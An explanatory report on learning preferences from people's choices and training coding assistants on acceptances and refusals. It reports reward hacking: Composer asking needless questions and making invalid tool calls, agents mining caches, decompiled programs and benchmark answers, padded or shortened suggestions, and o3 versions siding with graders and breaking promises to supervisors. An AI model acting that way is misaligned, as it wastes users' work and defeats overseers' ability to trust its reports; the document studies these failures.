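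Jeon and colleagues extend this to behaviour that hardly looks like a choice. They call behaviour a "reward-rational choice" if a developer can specify the options the person was choosing from and what each would mean for the robot's actions. The logit rule then gives the probability of that behaviour under any candidate reward.

A person who switches off a robot could have done nothing and let it finish what it was about to do. Pressing the button leaves the robot standing where it is, so the press is evidence that standing still was better. The instruction "Do not go into the water" works in a similar way. A robot that never moved would obey it, but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said something else. Even an untrodden carpet is evidence, since the people who live there must have been walking round it.

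Jeon and colleagues also cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on whether it did better or worse than they expected. If chatbot users do the same, a thumbs down would mean that an answer was worse than the user expected, and the same answer could get a thumbs up from someone who expected less.

A programmer using the coding assistant can insert the suggested line or keep typing. The first option leads to a file with the suggested line, and the second to a file with whatever the programmer would have written. Undoing the insertion an hour later is another choice with its own pair of options. A system can combine such signals by multiplying their probabilities if they are independent once the reward is known.

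The rationality parameter *b* determines how much each signal counts. Suppose a developer thinks a user is equally likely to like or dislike short variable names. The developer also assumes that a user who likes them would accept a suggestion containing them 80% of the time, and a user who dislikes them 20% of the time. Two acceptances then raise the probability that the user likes short names from 50% to 94%. If the developer assumes a lower *b*, so that the rates are 60% and 40%, the same two acceptances raise it only to 69%.

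All of this depends on correctly identifying the options the person was choosing between, and in most of these cases nobody showed the person a list. If a programmer kept typing because they never noticed a suggested line, the system would treat that as a refusal and lower its estimate of the line's value. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

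### One record, three explanations

These methods all assume that people tend to choose what they want, however unreliably. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without that assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting policy, which is what the person would do in each possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the entire policy, so further observation can't resolve any remaining doubt about the reward.

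Much doubt remains, because different pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Suppose a programmer always accepts tidy lines and refuses untidy ones.

| Planner | Reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever scores highest | +1 for tidy code, −1 for untidy code | Inserts tidy lines |
| Anti-rational: does whatever scores lowest | −1 for tidy code, +1 for untidy code | Inserts tidy lines |
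| Indifferent: inserts tidy lines regardless of the score | 0 for everything | Inserts tidy lines |

The same construction works for any policy. The rational version assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational version reverses both the planner and the reward, which leaves the choices unchanged because the two reversals cancel out. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it fits any reward.

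The acceptance formula has the same symmetry. An 80% acceptance rate fits both *b* = 1 with an advantage of 1.39 and *b* = −1 with an advantage of −1.39. In the second case, the programmer tends to choose the worse option and would be better off without the suggestions. Developers rule out the second case by requiring *b* to be positive, but no number of acceptances could show that this assumption is correct.

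An assistant that acts on the wrong reward could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward. The observer can't rule out that reward, because every reward fits the person's behaviour.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help to infer a reward from inconsistent choices. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

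1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the policy, and cannot be much shorter than the shortest one.
2. The three explanations in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A realistic explanation needs more than the policy. It also has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes, and how bad each one was.
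4. Reversing the realistic planner and reward takes only a few more characters. Even an observer who had found the true explanation would have no reason of simplicity to prefer it to its exact opposite.

The first, second and fourth steps can be proved for any programming language that can express operations such as "reverse this" briefly. The third is a conjecture, though Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about how complicated human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of that effect for each product and person. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

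Nobody seriously believes that the programmer is anti-rational, but we reject that explanation because of what we know about people in general, not because of anything in the log. Sen reached a similar conclusion about the dinner guest and the last apple. In practice, the harder cases are habits like eating Doritos whenever they are in the pantry, which one observer may read as a want and another as a mistake. The two observers would predict the same behaviour but offer the person different help.

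### Assumptions that narrow the field

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. The result applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would let a system infer the rest from data.

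The logit rule with a positive *b* is one such assumption. It allows for random slips but not for mistakes that always go the same way. Under this rule, someone who means to be in bed by eleven but watches another episode every night appears to have a strong preference for television. Some researchers have therefore built particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner and inferred them together with the preferences. Their systems can correct for those biases but will still treat any other consistent mistake as a preference.

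Watching people in varied settings also helps. If the canal path closes and the cyclist takes a longer route through a park, scenery becomes a better explanation than distance. Armstrong and Mindermann give a harder example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches the bet and the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that Bob has the weaker hand. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites, and either explains the call.

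An observer could learn more from a game in which Alice had already seen Bob's cards, since her beliefs about them would no longer be in doubt. But the observer must first assume that Alice wants the same thing in both games and acts on what she has seen. These are reasonable assumptions about her planner. Without them, watching a greater variety of games would not be enough, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Alice would do in every possible game and still cannot infer her reward.

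*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) combines learning from people's choices with asking them what they want. Its premise is that two options usually differ in many ways at once. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted smaller classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, but a standard Bradley-Terry model can attribute the choice to either difference. The team used a language model to generate ten plausible considerations for moral dilemmas, such as privacy, and ten for films, such as emotional depth. About 900 participants then made 20 choices each. After every choice, some of them saw a plain-language description of what the system had inferred about them and could correct it.

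Limiting the system to the ten considerations made it 7 to 8 percentage points better at predicting choices it had not seen than limiting it to ten random combinations of features. This gain came from assumptions about which reasons people have, before anyone made corrections. Corrections added another 2.3 to 4.5 points in three of the four groups that could make them. The fourth group chose films and could only confirm or delete the system's guesses. Their corrections did not improve its predictions, but they still preferred the description of their tastes that included those corrections.

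People's accounts of themselves are useful evidence, but they need interpreting too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. What someone says is also part of their behaviour, so an observer has to make assumptions about their honesty and self-knowledge before believing it. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting further choices, but a wrong reward can also predict choices well if errors in the planner compensate for it.

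When someone gives two different answers to the same question, a system also needs a way to decide which to rely on. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions over time by relying on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. A system should ignore a reversal caused by tiredness, but should replace the old answer if the participant had reconsidered. A logit model with fixed values treats both kinds of reversal as noise, so its estimate falls somewhere between the two answers.

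### When an AI agent does the choosing

Consumers can now have AI agents buy things for them. The agent picks one of the products on sale, and the consumer may never see the rest. Suleymanov (2026) uses choice data to ask whose preferences such an agent follows (*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*).

In Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model, the agent follows the person's preferences with probability *α* and its own the rest of the time. Both sets of preferences obey Luce's rule. If *v*ₚ stands for the person's weights and *v*ₐ for the agent's own, the agent takes option *x* from menu *S* with probability

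$$P_{\text{agent}}(x \text{ from } S) = \alpha\,\frac{v_p(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v_p(y)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v_a(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v_a(y)}$$

Suleymanov calls *α* compliance, and calls the similarity between the two sets of weights alignment. An agent with perfect compliance and an agent with perfect alignment buy exactly the same things, but they carry different risks. A small drop in compliance does the person little harm if the agent's preferences are close to theirs, but could do a lot if the preferences are very different.

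An analyst who has both the agent's choices and the person's can use the model to separate the person's preferences from the agent's own. Suppose a shop sells kettles A, B and C. The person's weights for them are 3, 2 and 1, the agent's own are 1, 2 and 3, and the agent follows the person half the time.

| Kettles on sale | The person's choices | The agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A 1/2, B 1/3, C 1/6 | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 |
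| A and B | A 3/5, B 2/5 | A 7/15, B 8/15 |

The agent seems to have no preference when all three kettles are on sale. But when C sells out, the agent's ratio of A to B purchases moves from 1:1 to 7:8, while the person's stays at 3:2. C was the agent's favourite, and the purchases that used to go to C now go mostly to B. Under the model, a shift like this shows that the agent has different preferences from the person and sometimes follows its own.

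The size of the shift gives the compliance. Write *S* for the full menu and *T* for the menu of A and B. The instability in the agent's own choices is

$$P_{\text{agent}}(A,S)\,P_{\text{agent}}(B,T) - P_{\text{agent}}(B,S)\,P_{\text{agent}}(A,T) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{15} - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{7}{15} = \tfrac{1}{45}$$

The analyst then evaluates the same expression with the agent's choices on *S* and the person's on *T*, and again with the roles exchanged. The two results add up to 2/45. In the model, the earlier figure always equals *α*(1 − *α*)*K* and this total always equals (1 − *α*)*K*, where *K* depends only on the two sets of preferences. Dividing the earlier figure by the total therefore gives *α*, which here is 1/2. Removing the person's share from the agent's choices leaves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 on the full menu, so the agent's own preferences are the reverse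 of the person's.

If the agent's choices match the person's exactly, the analyst cannot tell compliance from alignment. If the analyst has only the agent's choices, and there are at least four options, the analyst can almost always recover both sets of weights, but not which belongs to whom. Suppose an agent follows the person's preferences three quarters of the time. Its record would look the same if the two sets of preferences were swapped and it followed the person's a quarter of the time. The analyst can still see how far apart the two sets are. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory and in ordinary use, to catch agents that defer to people only when someone is watching. This would require a way to tell a compliance rate of *α* from one of 1 − *α* in the ordinary records, such as data on the person's own choices.

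The model also relies on strong assumptions. Compliance has to be the same on every menu, so the model does not fit an agent that follows instructions when buying groceries but not when buying insurance. Preferences must stay fixed, and the analyst needs enough repeated choices from the same menus to estimate the probabilities well. Luce's axiom must also hold. If two of the kettles were nearly identical, a perfectly loyal agent's ratios could shift between menus because its owner's did. In the laboratory, the analyst can check for this by testing the person's own ratios and by seeing whether different menus give the same *α*. For a real shopping agent, the analyst is unlikely to have either the person's ratios or a menu that repeats dozens of times. Suleymanov's examples use invented numbers.

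Even so, the model shows that once agents do the shopping, a shop's purchase log may reflect a mixture of its customers' preferences and those of their agents. A developer who trained on that log as though the customers had made every choice would pass some of the current agent's preferences on to the next one. Customers still choose whether to keep or return the kettle when it arrives, but returning it takes effort, and many people will keep one they would not have picked.

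## Training a model on acceptances and refusals

To train a coding assistant on its users' choices, a developer repeats five steps, several times a day if the assistant is busy enough.

1. The assistant shows a suggestion, and the system logs it with the surrounding code.
2. A rule classes the user's reaction as an acceptance or a refusal.
3. A formula converts the reaction into a reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded suggestions more likely.
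5. The developer releases the adjusted model, and users' reactions to it start the next round.

Users already react to the suggestions they see, so the developer can train the model directly on those reactions, without the reward model that RLHF needs. The developer still has to decide what counts as a refusal and how heavily to penalize one, and both decisions affect what the model learns.

### What counts as a refusal

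An acceptance is easy to record because the programmer presses a key, but a refusal often leaves no clear trace. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open system that copies Cursor's method, using a coding plugin called Continue. The plugin records a refusal if the programmer makes any other edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds.

This rule counts as refusals both suggestions the programmer never looked at and a long suggestion that takes eleven seconds to read. A programmer may also read a suggestion, be reminded of a function's name and type their own version. The plugin records a refusal even though the suggestion helped.

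Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, measured how much a log of this kind leaves out. They asked 21 users of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, to review their sessions and use a set of twelve labels to mark what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. A model given only the log predicted their acceptances and refusals with 62% accuracy, and adding the labels raised this to 84%. Acceptance therefore depended heavily on what the programmer was doing, so a kind of suggestion that tends to appear while people are typing fast will be refused more often, however good it is.

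A developer can avoid some of this ambiguity by looking at what the programmer eventually wrote. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent Cloud that does this. The system records the code immediately before and after the cursor, then tracks what the programmer writes between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the code on either side. It treats the code in the gap at that point as the right answer. A second language model trims that code to the length of one suggestion, and the assistant is trained to produce the result. A programmer who ignores a suggestion and types something else therefore supplies a correction, whatever the reason for ignoring it.

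The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. People accept short suggestions more readily, so part of the rise may come from the trimming, which aims for suggestions that a user can check in seconds. The method assumes that the code programmers leave behind is correct, but sometimes it isn't.

### A reward with a threshold

A suggestion that the user doesn't want is a distraction, so an assistant has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues use a simplified version of Cursor Tab's reward to explain how it learned this. The simplified reward is meant to train a model to show a suggestion only if there is at least a 25% chance that the user will accept it.

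| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user refuses the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive when *p* is above 25% and negative when it is below. It is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Showing nothing always gives a reward of 0, so a policy that maximises the reward shows the first suggestion and withholds the second.

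The same method works for any threshold *t*. With a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a refusal, the average is

$$(1-t)\,p - t\,(1-p) = p - t$$

Only the ratio of the two rewards affects the threshold. Rewards of +3 and −1 also put it at 25%, because three refusals cancel out one acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the model's ability to jump to other places in the code.

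Users' choices supply *p*, but the developer picks *t*, which expresses how bad an unwanted suggestion is compared with how good a wanted one is. Mozannar and colleagues derive a threshold from the programmer's time. Showing a suggestion costs the time spent waiting for it and checking it. If the programmer accepts, they spend time editing it, and if they refuse, they write the code themselves. Assuming that writing the code takes equally long whether or not they saw a suggestion first, showing it saves time on average only if *p* exceeds

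$$p^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time} - \text{editing time}}$$

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 2 seconds to check. If the code would take 12 seconds to write and the suggestion needs 4 seconds of editing, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. For a line that would take 3 seconds to write and needs no editing, the threshold is 2/3, or about 67%. A single threshold for all suggestions is therefore a compromise. Mozannar and colleagues would have preferred to calculate the time saved by each suggestion, but their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they predicted acceptance instead.

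### From reactions to a new policy

The algorithm now has to work out how to change the parameters to raise the average reward. It uses the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *J*(*θ*) for the average reward, *s* for the situation, and *a* for the output. *π*_θ(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy produces that output in that situation. *R* is the reward, and 𝔼 means an average. The symbol ∇ stands for the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes.

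For each logged suggestion, the algorithm finds the parameter changes that would have made it more likely and multiplies them by the reward. It then averages the results over the log to get the direction in which to change the parameters. A suggestion that earned 0.75 shifts the average towards making that suggestion more likely, and one that earned −0.25 shifts it towards making that suggestion less likely. The algorithm doesn't need a theory of how users decide, because their decisions affect the calculation only through *R*.

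The formula holds only if the outputs come from the policy that the algorithm is adjusting. Suppose the policy can show line A or line B at some point in a program. Users accept A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, so the average rewards are 0.15 and 0.35. If the policy shows A with probability *q*, the average reward is 0.15*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*). This falls by 0.20 for each unit increase in *q*, so the algorithm should make B more likely.

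If the current policy shows each line half the time, the slope of log *q* is 1/0.5 = 2 for a logged A, and the slope of log(1 − *q*) is −2 for a logged B. The estimates from new and old data are

$$\text{current policy's data:}\quad 0.5 \times 2 \times 0.15 \;-\; 0.5 \times 2 \times 0.35 = -0.20$$

$$\text{old policy's data:}\quad 0.8 \times 2 \times 0.15 \;-\; 0.2 \times 2 \times 0.35 = +0.10$$

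The old policy showed A 80% of the time, so its log contains enough acceptances of A that the algorithm would make A more likely, even though users prefer B. An algorithm can correct for this by weighting the examples differently, but the correction becomes unreliable as the new policy diverges from the old one.

Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, about 25 to 33 million arrive in that time. Few other services have enough users to work this way. RLinf's team didn't have enough, so it used scores from another language model instead of users' reactions. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which shows that the training system works but not that real users would accept more of the model's suggestions.

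Even fresh data don't show whether a user would have welcomed a suggestion that the policy withheld, because the reward for showing nothing is 0 either way. The policy therefore has to keep showing some doubtful suggestions, or the data will never show that users have started to want them.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

The new Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are proportional, the number of accepted suggestions was

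$$0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$$

times what it had been, so it barely moved. Suppose users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same amount of work, the new model would make 79 suggestions and users would again accept about 30, but they would refuse 49 instead of 70. Under the simplified reward, the total would more than double, from 5 to 10.6, almost entirely because of the missing refusals.

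Jackson and colleagues set out to reduce interruptions, and the reduction they achieved is a real benefit. But the figures do not show that the suggestions the model still made were more helpful. The accepted suggestions might have been longer or better than before, but a count of acceptances doesn't measure length or quality.

GitHub got similar results with a different training method for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. It trained the model by reinforcement learning, with another AI model grading the edits, and used people's acceptances only to compare finished versions. The last column below is the product of the changes in the two columns before it.

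| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub trained the May model to make fewer suggestions because developers had complained of too many. The model's results suggest that a company can produce the pattern Cursor reported without using acceptances as the reward. The two products differ too much for their results to show which method works better.

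### Acceptance favours short suggestions

A model can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less code at a time. Suppose it has a five-line suggestion, each line independently has an 80% chance of being right, and the user accepts only if everything shown is right. The user then accepts the whole suggestion 33% of the time, and Cursor's simplified reward averages 0.08. If the model shows the same lines one at a time, the reward averages 0.55 per line, or 2.75 in total, but the user is interrupted five times instead of once.

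Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias in a model that predicted acceptance. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, from the first token (a word or part of one) to the end, and found the version the model rated most likely to be accepted. When the program already contained a line or more of the solution, the top-rated version covered no more than a fifth of the remaining code in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token. The bias did not appear when the program contained only a description of the task. The model was also trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short to begin with.

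GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports the same problem in practice. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then padded its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary commentary.

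Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* describes how the company dealt with both ways of inflating the acceptance rate in another code editor. It held the frequency of suggestions constant and aimed to increase the total amount of code that users accepted. The new model produced on average 54% more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate. In interviews, however, some users called a model too aggressive while others called the same model not bold enough. Cognition now lets each user choose how bold the model should be.

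### Filters and labelled examples

A simpler way to train on acceptances than reinforcement learning on live users is to leave the model alone and add a filter that hides suggestions users will probably refuse. In 2022, Parth Thakkar examined Copilot's code and found a filter that calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues think the score probably estimated the chance of acceptance.

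Mozannar and colleagues built a more elaborate filter from the logs of 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions. It first uses only the code and the user's recent behaviour. If someone has refused the last 30 suggestions, the system doesn't need to generate another. In less obvious cases, it generates the suggestion and then decides whether to show it. On past data, the filter could hide 25% of suggestions, and users had refused about 95% of the hidden ones.

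It could also hide 53% of suggestions, of which users had refused 91%. Users accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions in the test data. Hiding 53 would remove nearly 5 that they had accepted, leaving about 18 acceptances among 47 suggestions. The acceptance rate would rise to 38%, but users would lose a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. Mozannar and colleagues put the new rate at 45.6%, which they expect is too high. Their formula subtracts too few lost acceptances from the total.

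A filter takes little compute, and the developer can change its threshold without retraining the model. But a filter can only withhold bad suggestions, whereas reinforcement learning can also teach the model to make better ones. Jackson and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for this reason, and because the model had already learned far more about code than a filter with 11 features could use.

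A developer can also train the model directly on a fixed set of outputs labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method for this when most training on human feedback required pairs of outputs. They took their inspiration from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The method scores each output by how much more likely it has become since training began:

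$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* the output, *π*_ref the starting model and *π*_θ the model in training. The value of an example is then

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta (r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the output is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the output is bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point *z*₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting version. The function *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) is the S-shaped curve from the logit rule, and *β* controls how quickly it flattens. Training minimises the average of *λ* − *v*, where *λ* is the weight for each kind of example. This makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely.

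The weights *λ*_D and *λ*_U do the same job as Cursor's rewards. Suppose users accept an output a fraction *p* of the time, so that it appears in the data with both labels. With the reference point held fixed, training makes the output more likely only if *p λ*_D exceeds (1 − *p*) *λ*_U, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}$$

Weights of 3 for acceptances and 1 for refusals again give a threshold of 25%. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that make good examples count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as bad ones. In a log with four refusals for every acceptance, *λ*_D is then 4 to 6 if *λ*_U is 1. This puts the threshold between 14% and 20%, at or just below the average acceptance rate.

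In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat training on pairs. On one model, it still beat training on pairs after the team discarded 90% of the good examples, which is encouraging for logs that consist mostly of refusals. The method also gives little weight to examples whose labels strongly conflict with what the model has learned. This helps when a label is wrong, as when a programmer was looking at the keyboard and missed a suggestion, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples that are labeled correctly. The evidence for using the method on acceptances is indirect, because the main experiments split existing comparisons into good and bad outputs and did not use reactions from people at work.

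### From single lines to whole tasks

By 2026, Cursor was also training its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. An agent reads files, runs commands and edits many parts of a program to complete a task, so the user reacts to much more than one line. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the reactions into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then runs the new version on benchmarks to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases it.

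Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and the measures are close to what the training rewards. An agent can raise the share of edits that users keep by attempting only safe ones, which is also a weakness of acceptance rates.

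Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question when an edit might fail. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question earns more. The same arithmetic applies to Cursor Tab, where showing nothing is often right. But Composer's users had asked for work, and a needless question wastes their time. Because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, and the amount of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

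Composer also learned to make invalid tool calls, which are badly formed instructions to read a file or run a program, on tasks it was likely to fail. Valid attempts at these tasks usually earned a bad reward, so training made them less likely. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid call, so those attempts earned no reward, good or bad, and became more common relative to valid ones. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

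Longer tasks also make each reaction harder to learn from. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one mistaken command among hundreds has little effect on the final reward, which doesn't show where the mistake was. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This gives precise feedback, but someone or something other than the user has to find the mistake and supply the hint.

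### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every part of the system that collects and processes reactions may have a flaw. They argue that the hacks are also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing shows that the score is wrong. Real users have work to finish and will notice if the model hasn't done it.

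Composer's own hacks only partly support this argument. Users could see when the agent issued a broken command or asked a pointless question, but Cursor's procedure discarded the broken commands and did not penalize the questions. Users' good judgement protects a model's training only if the reward reflects it. Cursor found the problem with the questions by watching how often the agent made edits, not by looking at the reward.

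Developers can monitor simulations too. Composer 2.5 trained on artificial tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a working program, and its reward depended on passing the program's tests. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a finished program to reconstruct the code it needed. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring. Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*, adds that agents searched a project's history and the internet for answers to benchmark problems. Developers could prevent this by removing the history and restricting internet access. They can also rerun the same simulated task to see whether a fix has worked, which they can't do with a real user's session.

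Real users are probably better at exposing failures that soon get in the way of their work. Code that crashes as soon as someone runs it can pass a weak test, but the person who runs it will undo the edit. Users give much less protection against faults they can't see. The argument for live training is therefore strongest where results are quick and visible and the developer also tracks measures that the reward leaves out.

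Robinson describes how Cursor uses both sources. Users' ratings, comments and reactions to different versions show Cursor where its models are weak. Cursor then builds tests and harder training tasks around those weaknesses, and the simulated tasks supply the reward. Users' records can also serve as training material. *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* reports that a model Cursor trained with SpaceXAI was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real exchanges between developers and agents, and with reinforcement learning on difficult problems.

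### Models that side with the grader

Composer's hacks were specific tricks that Cursor could fix one at a time. Reinforcement learning may also teach a model a more general tendency to do whatever it believes earns a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The reward in such a run comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs.

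A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to help its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To tell them apart, the team changed what the model believed by training two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy writes what it believes the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

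Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others. The results changed much less over training when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties.

The team then tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents now set the grader against OpenAI's leadership.

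| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks more honest than the early one if it thinks the grader wants honesty, and much less honest if it thinks the grader wants results. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change.

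These experiments used an automated scorer as the grader, so they do not show that training on users' acceptances has the same effect. When the reward comes from users, pleasing the grader should more often mean pleasing the user. But the reward still depends on the developer's rules for turning reactions into numbers, such as a ten-second limit or a zero for asking a question. Where those rules match what users want, a model that had learned to follow the rules would earn the same acceptances as one that had learned to help, and developers could not distinguish the two from any log of those cases.

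## Behavioural signals compared with annotators and benchmarks

Programmers run the code they accept, so their reactions soon reflect whether it works. Most conversations with a chatbot have no such check. Meta has published two detailed accounts of how its teams used user behaviour to improve chatbots. One team rewarded its model for replies that users would probably mark with a heart. The other wanted people to use its chatbots more and tested several behavioural signals, but still took most of its reward from paid annotators.

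### Who judges, and what they can see

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cover letter. They know the job and their own history, and will send the letter if it is good enough. An annotator follows the developer's guidelines to compare two letters written for a stranger. A benchmark might check that the letter is under 300 words and mentions every qualification on a list.

| | Users' behaviour | Annotators | Benchmarks |
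|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement it is | People using the system for their own ends | People the developer hires and instructs | The test's makers, who choose the questions and the scoring rule |
| What they stand to lose | Time, money or work if they act on a bad output; nothing if they only tap an emoji | Pay and future work | Little beyond their reputation |
| What they can see | Their own situation, but usually only one output | Two or more outputs, but little of the user's situation | Only what the scoring rule checks |
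| How much data there is | Millions of records a day on a large service, though deliberate reactions are rare | As many comparisons as the developer can pay for | Hundreds or thousands of questions, which developers can reuse |
| How a model can game it | A pleasing tone, safe or short outputs, a well-timed goodbye | Length, formatting and anything else that looks good to a reader | Leaked answers, or skills too narrow to help outside the test |

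The user has the most to lose from a bad application letter, but only some of their actions are strong evidence of what they want. Sending the letter and tapping a heart are both behavioural signals, but sending is much stronger evidence because it commits the user to the letter. Annotators risk their pay if a reviewer rejects their work, so they have a good reason to follow the guidelines but little reason to care whether the applicant gets an interview.

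The right choice of judge also depends on what the judgements are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to more cases, supply independent evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide what the system should do as representatives of the wider population. A developer that wants its judgement extended should check annotators' answers against its guidelines. In the second role, the same check would make the evidence less independent, and in the third it would overrule the annotators' authority.

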